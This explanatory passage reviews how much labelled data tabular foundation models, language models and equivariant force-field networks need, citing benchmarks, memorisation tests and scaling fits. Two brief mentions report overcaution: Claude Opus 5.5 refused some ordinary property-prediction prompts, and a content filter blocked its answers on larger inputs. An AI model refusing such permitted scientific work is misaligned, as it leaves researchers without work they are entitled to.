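In *TabICLv2*, Qu, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) compared language models with their own tabular foundation model on nine small classification datasets. The table shows the average accuracy.

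| Labelled examples | Qwen3.5-112B | Claude Opus 4.6 | TabICLv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 51.1% | 53.6% | 51.5% |
| 16 | 53.1% | 54.1% | 58.6% |
| 64 | 57.4% | 60.6% | 65.9% |

Claude was slightly ahead of TabICLv2 with 8 examples and behind from 16 onwards. Claude reached 60.6% accuracy with 64 examples. TabICLv2 passed that level between 16 and 64 examples, so Claude's data multiple relative to TabICLv2 is between 1 and 4. If TabICLv2's accuracy rises by equal steps each time the data doubles, it reaches 60.6% with about 23 examples, a multiple of 2.7. The same calculation gives about 0.8 at 8 examples and 1.6 at 16. Nine datasets are too few for precise figures, but the multiple clearly grows with the amount of data. TabICLv2 did this well even though it was pretrained only on tables with at least 300 labelled rows.

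Grushina, Kuvshinova and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Even Need More Data?*, gave language models only the column names and a description of the task, with no labelled examples. On 32 real datasets with two classes each, GPT-4o-mini, a small, old model, came close to a commercial version of TabPFN that had 16 labelled examples. The score was the probability that a row from the positive class ranks above one from the negative class, which is 0.5 for guessing. The paper gives two sets of averages: 0.72 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.73 for TabPFN in one, and 0.71 and 0.75 in the other. Both models scored lower on eight datasets published after GPT-4o-mini's training data ended, so memorised tables are probably not the main reason for GPT-4o-mini's good result.

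However, the scoring favours models given no examples. Grushina and colleagues replaced every score below 0.5 with 1 minus that score, arguing that a user could reverse the ranking. A user without labelled data wouldn't know that the ranking was backwards. If a model scored 0.4 on half the datasets and 0.6 on the other half, its real average would be 0.5, but this method would report 0.6.

The same problem affects another of their findings, that language models given no examples are useful only when a dataset's intrinsic dimensionality is below about 9. Intrinsic dimensionality is an estimate of how many independent quantities underlie the columns. The threshold comes from artificial tables with masked column names, where a model given no examples cannot know which class is which. When there are few dimensions, an arbitrary ranking is more likely to line up with the classes by chance, either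 forwards or backwards. The reported decline from 0.61 to 0.53 may therefore be weak evidence of what the models know.

A language model that can write and run code could load the table from a file and train a boosted tree on it or call TabPFN. The length of the prompt would then no longer limit the number of rows, and accuracy would depend mainly on the tool. *The Illusion of Replacement* (Rezaee, 2026), a review of 186 papers, calls this orchestration and separates it from prediction by the language model itself. The distinction may not matter to a scientist who only wants good predictions. Such a system needs roughly as many examples as its tool does, so a useful test would compare it with a standard program that tunes the same tools automatically.

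### How a tabular foundation model works

A tabular foundation model also reads the labelled rows as context, but its developers train it only to make predictions this way. Most of these models learn entirely from artificial tables. To make a table for TabICLv2, a program generates a random network of causes and effects. It assigns random numbers to the points that have no causes, then calculates every other point from its causes with a randomly chosen function, such as a small neural network or a set of decision trees. Some of the points become input columns, one becomes the target to predict, and the rest stay hidden, like unmeasured causes in real data. The program discards tables in which the input columns do not help to predict the target.

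During training, the model receives the labelled rows of one artificial table, D_train, and the remaining rows without their labels. Training minimises

L(θ) = average of −log q_θ(y_test | x_test, D_train)

over all the tables, where q_θ is the probability that a model with weights θ gives to the correct label y_test of a row x_test. The model can't do well by memorising any one table, because the next has different columns and different rules. It has to learn a general procedure for getting from labelled rows to predictions. If the artificial tables resemble real ones closely enough, that procedure also works on a chemist's spreadsheet.

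To make predictions, TabICLv2 first compares the values within each column, then combines each row's values into a single vector, and finally uses attention between rows so that each unlabelled row can use information from the labelled ones. By default, it repeats this process eight times with the columns in different orders and averages the results.

Pretraining used about 35 million artificial tables. More than 90% of them had 1,024 rows, for a total of over 30 billion rows. Because none of the rows are real, the model cannot have memorised a benchmark. Each version of the model (one predicts classes and the other predicts numbers) took only about 25 days to pretrain on a single high-end GPU.

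### Standings against tuned trees and networks

The main public comparison is TabArena, which has 51 real tables with up to 150,000 rows. It ranks models by Elo rating, a system borrowed from chess. If models A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, then

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

A lead of 300 points therefore means winning about 85% of the time.

The newest results are in *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (Qu, Hudovernik and colleagues, 2026). In October 2026, NVIDIA's largest model, Kumo Tabular-L, had the highest rating of any single model, at 1,962. Another tabular foundation model, LimiX-2, was effectively tied with it at 1,952. The best tuned and ensembled trees and neural networks were more than 300 points below even the smallest Kumo model. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026) also reports a lead over trees: the May version of TabPFN beat the tuned and ensembled versions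 of XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost in at least 80% of comparisons.

An Elo rating counts wins and ignores their size, so a model that is 1% more accurate on every table gets the same rating as one that is 30% more accurate. Margins can be small. On 59 of a separate set of 101 tables, the errors of Kumo Tabular-L and LimiX-2 were within 1% of each other.

TabArena mostly tests models on rows from the same source as the training rows. Scientists often need predictions for a new hospital or for next year. BeyondArena includes such cases among its 142 tables. The test rows are a random selection in 103 tables, come from a later time than the training rows in 21, and come from groups absent from the training data in 18. *TabAbax* (2026), a report on another tabular model, states that 27 BeyondArena tables have more than 100,000 rows.

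*Beyond IID* (June 2026), which introduced BeyondArena, found that openly available tabular foundation models did well on tables with up to 100,000 training rows, but tuned conventional methods beat them on larger tables and on groups absent from the training data. *OrionMoE-v1.0* (2026), for example, reports an overall classification rating between 1,089 and 1,166 for OrionMoE, but a rating of 1,009 when the test rows came from a later time and 979 when they came from new groups.

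Newer models have narrowed the gap. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (September 2026) reports first place overall on BeyondArena. Tuned and ensembled multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), plain neural networks trained from scratch on each table, were still ahead on large tables and on tables whose test rows come from later times or new groups. Many of the tables with later test rows are also large, so the two effects are hard to separate. On tables with up to 100,000 rows, TabPFN-3.5 matched the best conventional methods on later times and new groups. However, for some of the grouped tables, Prior Labs also gave its model the column that identifies the group, a slight departure from the benchmark's usual procedure.

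Kumo Tabular-L has since taken the lead, with 1,426 points to TabPFN-3.5's 1,376. It too ranks lowest on new groups and on tables with more than 100,000 rows.

Most of these results come from the developers of the models. Public benchmarks reduce the risk of bias by fixing the tables and the scoring, but the same people often work on both the benchmarks and the models. David Holzmüller worked on TabArena, TabICLv2 and Kumo Tabular, and Frank Hutter worked on TabArena and TabPFN. Lennart Purucker, first author of the BeyondArena paper, also worked on TabPFN, which makes the paper's critical findings about such models more credible.

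### Up to a million rows

Prior Labs built TabPFN-3 to handle larger tables. It accepts a million rows with up to 200 columns, 100,000 rows with 2,000 columns, or 1,000 rows with 20,000 columns. On 13 tables with between 100,000 and a million training rows, it was more accurate overall than boosted trees tuned for eight hours. Prior Labs also tested the four largest tables with 100,000, 250,000, 500,000 and a million training rows, and TabPFN-3 had the best average score at each size.

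This result and *Beyond IID* can both be right, although they seem to conflict. Prior Labs chose the 13 tables itself and compared its model mainly with boosted trees and TabICLv2. On BeyondArena's large tables, the strongest competitors are tuned MLPs. A pretrained model may therefore outperform boosted trees on a million rows and still do worse than a neural network trained on the same table.

One reason large tables are difficult is that attention spreads over more and more rows. Suppose one training row is very relevant to a prediction and its attention score is 5 points higher than all the others. Its share of the attention among n rows is

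e⁵ / (e⁵ + n − 1),

which is 60% for 100 rows but only 1.5% for 10,000. TabICLv2 counters this by multiplying the scores by a factor that grows with the logarithm of n. With a factor of exactly log n and a lead of s points, the relevant row's share becomes n^s / (n^s + n − 1), which approaches 100% as n grows if s is above 1. TabPFN-3 uses the same method.

Tabular foundation models seem to work best on tables no longer than those they were pretrained on. NVIDIA trained Kumo Tabular-L first on tables with 1,024 rows, then on tables with up to 10,240 and finally on tables with up to 60,000. After the first stage, the model was as good as the finished version on real tables with up to about 1,000 training rows. After the second stage, it was as good on those with up to about 10,000.

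Computing requirements also limit tabular foundation models, because the work of attention grows with the square of the number of training rows. Kumo Tabular-L makes its predictions by averaging 16 runs. When a table has more than 200,000 training rows, each run uses only a random sample of 200,000, whereas a network trained from scratch can learn from every row.

### Explosives and atomic nuclei

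Few scientific tables come near these limits. *Accurate predictions of properties of energetic materials with tabular foundation models* is a good example because the data are scarce (measuring explosives is dangerous) and because the work was done by researchers at two Norwegian institutes who did not develop TabPFN. The paper compares TabPFN with XGBoost and with Chemprop, a specialised network that treats a molecule as a graph of atoms and bonds. XGBoost and TabPFN received lists of calculated molecular properties. The table shows the typical error (root mean square) on compounds left out of the training data.

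| Property | Compounds | XGBoost | Chemprop | TabPFN-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact energy that sets off an explosion (log₁₀ joules) | 516 | 0.320 | 0.337 | 0.284 |
| Decomposition temperature (K) | 565 | 54.2 | 65.1 | 48.8 |
| Crystal density (g/cm³) | 12,792 | 0.0361 | 0.0339 | 0.0314 |

TabPFN's error was 10% to 13% lower than XGBoost's on all three datasets. Compared with Chemprop's, it was 16% and 25% lower on the two small datasets but only 7% lower on the large one. This fits the idea that pretraining mainly makes up for a lack of examples, although the three properties also differ in other ways. *Accurate predictions of properties of energetic materials with tabular foundation models* tuned XGBoost but ran Chemprop with its default settings, so a carefully tuned Chemprop might do better. On the density data, TabPFN took about 32 seconds per run, while tuning and training XGBoost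 took almost seven minutes.

Yang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic Study of Proton, Two-Proton, Alpha, and Cluster Radioactivity Half-Lives*, used TabPFN to correct a physical theory of nuclei that decay by emitting a particle. The theory calculates how quickly the particle escapes, but not how likely it is to form inside the nucleus. TabPFN estimated this likelihood from 12 quantities, such as the numbers of protons and neutrons and the energy released.

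For 583 measured half-lives, the theory alone had a typical error of 2.383 on a logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 240. With TabPFN, the error fell to 0.423, a factor of 2.6, but that figure includes nuclei whose half-lives TabPFN had been given as examples. For nuclei whose half-lives it had not been given, the average error over 100 random splits was 0.510, a factor of 3.2.

The improvement is real but looks larger than it should, because the uncorrected theory sets the missing factor to 1. Yang and colleagues compare their results with established physical formulas. Measuring how much of the gain comes from pretraining would also require giving the same 12 quantities to a boosted tree or a small neural network.

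The reduction in error also varied with the type of decay. It was about 88% for alpha decay, which had 498 examples, but only 19% for the emission of two protons at once, which had 17.

### Images and words as tables

In *Tabular foundation models for non-tabular tasks*, Nakerst, Brennan and colleagues (2026) tested how far this general method extends. They wrote images and words as rows of numbers, gave them to TabPFN-3 and measured its accuracy as they added examples. None of these researchers develops TabPFN.

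The first task was to recognise handwritten digits. Each image became a row of 784 brightness values, with nothing to indicate which pixels were next to each other. With one example per digit, TabPFN-3 was right 22.5% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. With 2,000 per digit, it was right 98.6% of the time. It beat LightGBM at every training-set size but was always behind a simple convolutional network, which has built-in assumptions that nearby pixels belong together and that the same shape can appear anywhere in the image. The convolutional network's lead was widest with few examples, so this inductive bias saved more data here than TabPFN-3's pretraining on artificial tables did.

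The second task was to tell French words from German ones. Each word became a row of 15 numbers, one per letter, with a = 1, b = 2 and so on. Neither TabPFN-3 nor LightGBM has built-in knowledge of spelling, so this task compares pretraining with training from scratch more directly. TabPFN-3 was more accurate with up to 100 words per language. LightGBM was ahead with 500, and with 10,000 it scored about 3 percentage points above TabPFN-3's 88.2%.

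The data multiple for TabPFN-3 relative to LightGBM was therefore below 1 for the small samples and above 1 for the large ones. LightGBM did best when it treated the letters as separate categories instead of numbers, which makes sense because alphabetical order has little to do with spelling. But LightGBM also overtook TabPFN-3 when both treated the letters as numbers, so encoding does not explain the whole difference.

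The hardest task was to sort small colour photographs into 100 classes, with each photograph given as 12,288 numbers. TabPFN-3's accuracy rose from 1.4% with one example per class to only 11.2% with 100. By default, the model used only about half of the pixel values. Compressing each image to 200 numbers solved that problem but raised accuracy by just 2 percentage points, which suggests that the main obstacle is that the model has no information about which pixels are neighbours.

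## Predicting molecular properties from sixty measurements

The smallest of the explosives datasets had 516 compounds, but dataset sizes in chemistry vary enormously. *General purpose models for the chemical sciences* (Alampara, Aneesh and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of training text in which the largest dataset is about three million times the size of the smallest, a dataset on hydrogen storage materials.

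Ostarkov and colleagues tested models with only 60 labelled molecules per task. They gave general-purpose language models the labelled examples in the prompt and compared them mostly with chemical foundation models, which are domain foundation models pretrained on molecular structures. GPT-6 Astra beat the best chemical model on five of the six tasks. Whether it would do as well on new compounds depends partly on whether it inferred the answers or recalled them from its training data.

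### What each model received

The language models received each molecule in SMILES, a notation that represents atoms and bonds as a line of text. Ethanol, for example, is CCO, with the hydrogen atoms implied. Each prompt named the property and its units but not the dataset, and the models could not run code.

Molecular structures are plentiful but measurements are scarce, so developers of chemical foundation models pretrain a network on tasks that require no laboratory work. The network learns to fill in hidden parts of molecules, or to reproduce simple quantities that a program can calculate from the structure. Once trained, it converts any molecule into a vector, called an embedding.

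Ostarkov and colleagues adapted eleven such models in three ways. They froze each network and trained a small prediction model, called a head, on its embeddings. They also fine-tuned all the weights and tried low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. The seven heads included two tabular foundation models, TabPFN-3.5 and TabICLv2.

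The same heads also took hand-designed descriptions of the molecules as input. One was a list of 43 descriptors, such as molecular weight, from the program RDKit. The other was a fingerprint, a list of 2,048 entries that record which small groups of atoms a molecule contains.

For each task, the team drew 100 molecules at random and split them 15 times into 50 for training, 10 for validation (choosing between methods) and 40 for testing. The language models received the 60 training and validation molecules together. Because all 15 splits used the same 100 molecules, the variation between splits does not show how much the scores would change with a different set of molecules.

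The score for numerical properties is

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

where yᵢ is the true value for molecule i, ŷᵢ is the prediction and ȳ is the average true value. Perfect predictions score 1, and predicting the average for every molecule scores 0. Anything worse than that is negative. The typical error is √(1 − R²) times the spread of the values, so even a score of 0.60 leaves an error of 63% of the spread.

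| Property | GPT-6 Astra | Best chemical model | Descriptors with a tabular model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total energy | 0.99 | 0.67 | not given |
| LUMO energy | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| Hydration free energy | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Solubility in water | 0.92 | −4.66 | 0.64 |
| Lipophilicity | 0.60 | 0.28 | not given |
| Inhibition of the enzyme BACE-1 | 0.47 | 0.70 | not given |

Lipophilicity is a compound's preference for an oily liquid over water, which affects how a drug moves through the body. The last row is a yes-or-no task with a different score, 2 × ROC-AUC − 1. ROC-AUC is the chance that a model ranks an inhibitor above a non-inhibitor. Astra's ROC-AUC was 0.74, and the best chemical model, ChemBERTa-2 with a TabPFN head, reached 0.85 and won in all 15 repeats.

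Gemini 4 Argon followed the same pattern as Astra, usually with slightly lower scores. Claude Opus 5.5 did better than Astra on solubility and hydration, but it refused some prompts about solubility, lipophilicity and BACE-1.

### The score of −4.66

On solubility, the best chemical model's sum of squared errors was 5.66 times that from always predicting the average, so its typical error was 2.4 times as large. The paper gives no cause, but doing worse than a constant prediction points to a fault in fitting or selection.

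The procedure described in the supplement could miss a fault of this kind. Ostarkov and colleagues chose the chemical model and adaptation method with the best average validation score, and each repeat had only 10 validation molecules. Before fitting a head, they also rescaled each entry of the embedding by its spread over the 60 labelled molecules, which include the validation molecules but not the test molecules.

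If an entry is almost constant in those 60 but quite different in one test molecule, rescaling could make it hundreds of times larger than anything in the training data, and a linear head would turn it into an absurd prediction. A validation molecule's entry can be at most about eight standard deviations from the average, because its own value increases the spread.

One such failure could explain the low average. If 14 repeats scored 0.7 and one scored −80, the mean would be −4.7. This explanation is unconfirmed, but even if it is wrong, the −4.66 is weak evidence of how well chemical models capture solubility. Comparing Astra's 0.92 with the descriptors' 0.64 is fairer.

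### How many measurements the language model saves

The energy of a molecule's LUMO (lowest unoccupied molecular orbital) indicates how readily the molecule accepts an electron. For this property, the chemical models' best scores were 0.72 with 100 molecules and 0.91 with 1,000, which puts the data multiple between 0.06 and 0.6, as calculated earlier.

Interpolating between the two scores gives a single estimate. If R² rises in a straight line as the logarithm of the number of molecules grows, the chemical models reach 0.85 at

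100 × 10^((0.85 − 0.72)/(0.91 − 0.72)) ≈ 480 molecules.

That is eight times Astra's 60, a data multiple of about 0.12. If the unexplained share of the variance, 1 − R², follows a power law instead, the estimate is about 350 molecules, or about six times Astra's number.

Both figures are rough. Among the chemical models, a frozen model with a trained head did best with 100 molecules, and SELFormer with LoRA did best with 1,000. The test sets came from different samples and contained 25 and 250 molecules for the chemical models and 40 for Astra. Descriptors with a tabular model scored 0.70 with 60 molecules, close to the best chemical model's 0.72 with 100, so the reduction in data needed may be smaller relative to the best available alternative.

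Astra's data saving also shrinks as the dataset grows. With 1,000 molecules, Astra scored 0.93. By the same two methods, the chemical models would need roughly 1,700 to 2,200 molecules to reach that score, about twice as many. Ostarkov and colleagues report a factor of about ten, but they compare Astra's 0.93 with the higher score of 0.97, which the best chemical model reached with 10,000 molecules.

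With each tenfold increase in data, the chemical models' unexplained share fell to about a third of its previous value. Astra's fell by only about half when its examples increased 17-fold. If both trends continued, the chemical models would overtake Astra at around 3,000 molecules, though two measurements are very little evidence for Astra's trend.

### Total energy is mostly arithmetic

Astra's highest score, 0.99 on total energy, is less impressive than it looks because a molecule's total energy depends mostly on which atoms it contains. The energies come from QM9, a collection of quantum-mechanical calculations for small molecules. Each carbon atom contributes about −1,030 eV, each oxygen atom about −2,040 eV and each hydrogen atom about −14 eV, while all the bonds together contribute only tens of electronvolts. Ethanol and dimethyl ether contain the same atoms in different arrangements,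 and their total energies, both about −4,200 eV, differ by about 0.5 eV.

A linear regression on the number of atoms of each element would therefore be accurate to within a few electronvolts. Total energies in QM9 have a standard deviation of roughly 1,000 eV, so its R² would be above 0.999. Astra's R² of 0.99 corresponds to a typical error of about 100 eV, which is far too large for comparing two arrangements of the same atoms. The chemical model did worse, with an R² of 0.67, but the gap between it and Astra mainly reflects how well each method recovered a sum over atoms.

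Molecular weight is also a sum over atoms. *Evaluating In-Context Learning in Large Language Models for Molecular Property Regression* reports that seven language models predicted it almost perfectly. The models became less accurate when the values were transformed nonlinearly, while conventional machine-learning methods were less affected. LUMO energy depends on how the atoms are connected, so Astra's result on that property is better evidence of chemical skill.

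### Chemical foundation models are often weak competitors

Replacing an ordinary head with TabPFN or TabICL raised the descriptors' R² from 0.57 to 0.64 on solubility, from 0.65 to 0.86 on hydration and from 0.52 to 0.70 on LUMO energy. Descriptors with a tabular model therefore beat the best chemical foundation model on all three. Ostarkov and colleagues suggest that the tabular models may have been pretrained on chemical tables. That can't explain TabICLv2's gains, because it was pretrained only on artificial tables. The gains more likely come from a better general method for learning from small tables.

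Other studies also find that pretraining on structures often adds little. *Benchmarking Pretrained Molecular Embedding Models for Molecular Representation Learning* (Praski, Adamczyk and Czech, 2025) tested 28 pretrained models on 25 classification datasets, and only one, CheMeleon, ranked above a simple fingerprint. Further tests on separate datasets found no clear difference between the two. *Budget-Sensitive Discovery Scoring* (2026) compared different inputs to the same kind of classifier for predicting activity against HIV, and reports a ROC-AUC of 0.85 for fingerprints, 0.81 for MoLFormer embeddings and 0.79 for ChemBERTa-2 embeddings.

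*The Few-Shot Unreliability of Molecular Foundation Models*, by Wijaya and Babaei, tested embeddings from three frozen chemical models on nine properties that matter in drug development, such as how the body absorbs and breaks down a compound. The training sets had 10 to 1,000 molecules, and the embeddings did worse than fingerprints at every size. With fewer than 100 molecules, they gave no useful improvement over predicting the average. This suggests that the physical properties in Ostarkov and colleagues' study are easier to learn from 60 molecules than many measurements in drug discovery.

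CheMeleon's embeddings can be very effective when TabPFN makes predictions from them. *Tabular foundation models for in-context prediction of molecular properties* (Ben Hicham, Rittig and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on 58 tasks with up to about 6,000 molecules. TabPFN with frozen CheMeleon embeddings was best or statistically tied for best on 50 tasks, compared with 24 for fine-tuned CheMeleon and 33 or 39 for TabPFN with hand-made descriptors, depending on the descriptors. CheMeleon was pretrained to reproduce descriptors, which may be why it does better than models that learned only to fill in missing atoms.

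Ostarkov and colleagues included CheMeleon with a TabPFN head among their candidates, so its omission can't explain Astra's lead at 60 molecules. However, they chose between about a hundred combinations using small validation sets, so they may have missed the best one. Testing only CheMeleon with TabPFN against Astra, chosen in advance, would avoid this problem.

The similarity between training and test molecules also affects which method performs best. *Do Larger Models Really Win in Drug Discovery?* (2026) compared four families of methods on drug-related tasks. Conventional machine learning won 38 of 52 comparisons when the researchers split the molecules at random, but only 11 of 52 when they separated the training and test molecules by structure. In the comparisons separated by structure, neural networks that read molecules as graphs or sequences won 40. Prediction rules written by language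 models won just one, but writing general rules is a different task from predicting values with labelled examples in the prompt.

### Shuffled labels

To check whether the language models had memorised the test values, Ostarkov and colleagues repeated each prompt with the 60 known values assigned to the molecules at random.

All three language models did better than the researchers expected. Some of Claude Opus 5.5's scores were so similar with shuffled and correct labels that the researchers suspected it had memorised the answers. But the model may instead have disregarded the shuffled labels and predicted the new molecules' properties from their structure, as a chemist probably would after seeing highly polar molecules labelled as water-repellent.

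The control can also miss memorisation, because a model that knows the published values might still follow the instruction to use the table, and so do badly when the table is wrong. The statistical rule flags a task as suspect when the 95% confidence intervals for the two conditions overlap. Refusals make a flag more likely because they leave fewer scores, which widens the intervals.

A more direct test of memorisation is to ask for a published value without giving any examples, then check the digits. A model that estimates well will often get the first digit right but match the second only about one time in ten, while a model that has memorised the value will get the later digits right too. *Molecular Déjà Vu* (Busch, Tacke and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to 22 language models and 12 datasets. On five datasets, more than half the models reproduced published values. The test detected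 memorised values 89% more often at the higher of two reasoning settings, so more reasoning can also help a model recall them.

### Tests on values the models had not memorised

*Do LLMs Know When They Are Wrong About Molecules?* (Busch, Tacke and colleagues, 2026) applied the digit test to seven newer models, including Astra, before measuring their accuracy. Six of the seven had memorised values from the solubility dataset that Ostarkov and colleagues also used. Astra reproduced 19% of the checked values to three significant figures, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 reproduced 37%.

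This memorisation gives the language models an advantage on solubility. With 976 labelled examples in the prompt, Astra's typical error was 44% lower than TabPFN's (0.28 against 0.50) on molecules whose value at least one model had reproduced, but only 16% lower (0.53 against 0.63) on the rest. Some of that remaining lead may come from values that Astra had memorised approximately.

The digit test found no memorised values for lipophilicity, BACE-1 or a 2025 dataset on a coronavirus enzyme, and none of the test molecules appeared in any of seven open collections of training text. The researchers gave the language models between 30 and 1,000 examples and trained eight other methods on the same molecules. The language models predicted the value for one molecule per prompt, and the researchers averaged three answers.

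With 30 examples, Sonnet 5.5 was more accurate than all eight methods on every dataset. Its lead was largest on lipophilicity, where its error was 0.60 and TabPFN's was 1.17. With 1,000 examples, TabPFN's error fell by about 47%, to roughly 0.62. TabPFN therefore needed at least 1,000 molecules to match Sonnet's accuracy with 30, a data multiple of about 0.03 or lower.

This saving is even larger than the one for LUMO energy, and exact recall probably does not explain it. But lipophilicity is a favourable case for language models because chemists have written a lot about it. On the two enzyme datasets, the language models had smaller leads and improved with more examples at about the same rate as the other methods. Four language models, including Astra, beat all eight methods with up to about 120 examples.

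The BACE-1 result seems to conflict with Ostarkov and colleagues' finding that a chemical model did better than Astra. But Ostarkov and colleagues predicted whether a compound inhibits the enzyme, while Busch and colleagues predicted how strongly. Busch and colleagues also did not test chemical foundation models, so ChemBERTa-2 with a TabPFN head might have beaten Astra there too. Including that model would show whether the results differ because of the type of prediction or the choice of competitors.

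Busch and colleagues also tested whether reasoning makes the models more accurate. Ostarkov and colleagues had concluded that it does, partly because Gemini Embedding 2, a general-purpose model that only converts text into vectors, predicted poorly and matched the chemical models only on LUMO energy. Busch and colleagues changed the reasoning setting of six language models and found little consistent effect on accuracy. Sonnet 5.5 produced no reasoning text at any setting, yet it was the most accurate model with 30 examples. A better explanation for the embeddings' poor results may be that Gemini Embedding 2 is a separate model, so its vectors do not reflect what Gemini 4 Argon has learned about molecules.

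Language models are not always practical, even with few measurements. Busch and colleagues excluded Claude Opus 5.5 because a content filter stopped its answers whenever they supplied 250 or more training molecules. On the two enzyme datasets, they also measured each method's accuracy on the half of its predictions with the lowest estimated uncertainty. On these predictions, the best conventional methods were about as accurate as the best language models and cost much less.

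### Hiding the chemistry

If language models need fewer measurements because they know chemistry, hiding the chemistry should remove this advantage. Busch, Tacke and colleagues (2026) tested this in *In-Context Molecular Property Prediction with LLMs*, using nine older models from the GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 families. In the strictest version, they called the property a "sample property", reversed and rescaled its values, and replaced every SMILES character with another. The patterns in the data remained, but a model could no longer easily recognise the molecules or the property.

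With 1,000 examples, the correlation between Gemini 2.5 Pro's predictions and the true lipophilicities fell from 0.72 to 0.35. For solubility, it fell only from 0.96 to 0.92, so the examples alone were enough to learn most of that relationship. In this strictest version, none of the language models clearly beat a linear regression that used only counts of the characters in each string. Their advantage at small sample sizes therefore seems to come mostly from knowledge of chemistry, and little from any special skill at finding patterns in numbers.

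Adding 60 examples to that knowledge made the older models' predictions worse in 19 of 27 combinations of model and dataset. With 1,000 examples, they did better than with 60 in 21 of the 27. Busch and colleagues suggest that 60 examples were too few to correct the models' mistaken expectations. This problem may be smaller in the newer models, which did well with 30 to 120 examples, although the two studies used different prompts.

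The older models were also tested on coronavirus measurements released after their training data ended, so they could not have memorised the answers. With no examples in the prompt, the median correlation between their predictions and the measured potencies was 0.37. They had learned something that applied to new measurements, but a correlation of 0.37 can account for only about 14% of the variation in potency between compounds.

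## Force fields: whether built-in symmetry still helps when data is plentiful

Measured properties are scarce in chemistry, but quantum-mechanical calculations are plentiful. Public collections now hold the calculated energies and forces of more than 100 million structures, enough to test whether a general architecture can match the accuracy of a specialised one as data grows. The general models in this section have fewer built-in constraints than the specialised ones. They learn from scratch on the same labelled calculations, and none has trained on text.

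### Energies that stay the same and forces that turn

An interatomic potential is a function V that takes the position and element of every atom and returns the energy of the whole structure. The force on atom j follows from how the energy changes when that atom moves:

f_j = −∂V/∂r_j

where r_j is the atom's position. A molecular simulation calculates the forces, moves every atom a tiny step, and repeats this, often millions of times. DFT is too slow for that, so chemists train networks to imitate it. Such a network is also called a force field.

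Space has no preferred direction, so any rotation R of a molecule leaves its energy unchanged and turns the forces with it:

V(R·r) = V(r) and f(R·r) = R·f(r).

A network could learn this from rotated copies of its training examples. Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials*, estimated how many copies each symmetry would require, assuming that the energy can change substantially when an atom moves by 0.1 Å (an ångström, Å, is a ten-billionth of a metre). Learning that the order of 30 neighbouring atoms is irrelevant would take 30! copies, or about 3 × 10^32. Learning that position is irrelevant would take about a million for a repeating cell 10 Å wide. For rotation, they counted the 0.1 Å patches on a sphere with a radius of 4 Å:

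4π × 4² / 0.1² ≈ 20,000.

This count covers only the direction of one outlying atom. Rotating the other atoms around the line to it would multiply the count by up to 250. But large datasets already contain similar groups of atoms in many orientations, so they supply some of the needed examples. Designers therefore almost always build in symmetry under reordering or shifting the atoms, but disagree about whether to build in rotational symmetry. "Unconstrained" below means without built-in rotational symmetry.

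### Four designs and 34 million molecules

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh compared four message-passing networks, in which each atom repeatedly collects information from its neighbours. None of the four depends on the order of the atoms or the position of the molecule, but they handle direction differently. The unconstrained network receives the raw vector from each atom to each neighbour. EGNN uses distances and keeps a set of vectors that rotate with the molecule. GemNet-OC uses distances and the angles between up to four atoms. eSEN uses spherical tensors, which also rotate with the molecule and can describe finer directional patterns than a single vector.

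Every network was trained on the 34 million molecules in a single pass. The loss combines energy and force errors. Its fitted floor was close to zero, so for a very large network the loss is approximately B · D^(−β), where D is the size of the training set in atoms. The last column gives the number of molecules, estimated from these fits, that each design would need to match the unconstrained network trained on all 34 million.

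| Network | B | Exponent β | Molecules needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 156 | 0.31 | 34 million |
| EGNN | 562 | 0.39 | 11 million |
| GemNet-OC | 1,820 | 0.50 | 2.0 million |
| eSEN | 134,600 | 0.75 | 1.5 million |

eSEN's large B does not make it inaccurate, because its loss falls so much faster. Putting the unrounded values into the formula for unequal exponents, with the unconstrained network as the generalist, gives

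D_G = (156.3/134,600)^(1/0.311) · D_S^(0.753/0.311) ≈ 3.7 × 10^(−10) · D_S^2.42.

The data multiple, D_G/D_S, therefore grows as D_S^1.42. With about 27 atoms per molecule, it works out as follows.

| Molecules for eSEN | Molecules for the unconstrained network | Data multiple |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 million | 34 million | 23 |
| 3.4 million | about 260 million | about 75 |
| 34 million | almost 70 billion | about 2,000 |

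The multiple grows about 26-fold with each tenfold increase in eSEN's data. Taking opposite ends of the confidence intervals for the two exponents gives growth factors from 6 to 90, so the rate of growth is much less certain than the growth itself.

All three rows involve some extrapolation. The fits cover the range from a tenth of the data to all of it, and according to them, eSEN trained on a tenth is already more accurate than the unconstrained network trained on all of it, so the two never reach the same loss within that range. The first row extends eSEN's curve slightly below the measured range, and the last extends the unconstrained network's curve 2,000-fold above it. A small error floor that the fit missed would completely change the figure in the last row.

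Extrapolated to smaller datasets, the two lines cross at about 160,000 molecules, below which the unconstrained network would be more accurate. That is far outside the fitted range, so it isn't a reason to prefer an unconstrained network for small datasets. But it illustrates a warning in the tutorial *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (2026) that a steeper curve doesn't necessarily mean better accuracy when data is scarce.

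### How much of the gain comes from symmetry

EGNN respects rotation exactly, as eSEN does, but its exponent is only 0.39. According to the fits, EGNN needs a third of the unconstrained network's data, while eSEN needs less than a twentieth. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from how much detail a network uses to describe directions and angles, and a smaller part from symmetry itself. In support of this, eSEN's loss fell faster with added computation when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh raised the highest order of its tensors from 2 to 4, although both versions are exactly symmetric.

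The four designs also differ in ways unrelated to symmetry. For example, GemNet-OC uses neighbouring atoms up to 10 Å away, while the others use only those up to 6 Å away. A cleaner test would compare a single design with and without rotational symmetry, keeping everything else the same.

The team also tried two ways of giving the unconstrained network some symmetry without redesigning it. One was a symmetry loss, which also penalised the network's errors in predicting the energy and forces of five rotated copies of each molecule. The data exponent rose slightly, but each molecule took six times as much computation. Loss fell with computation at the same rate as before, but was higher for the same amount of computation. The team tested only one version of this loss, with a single weight.

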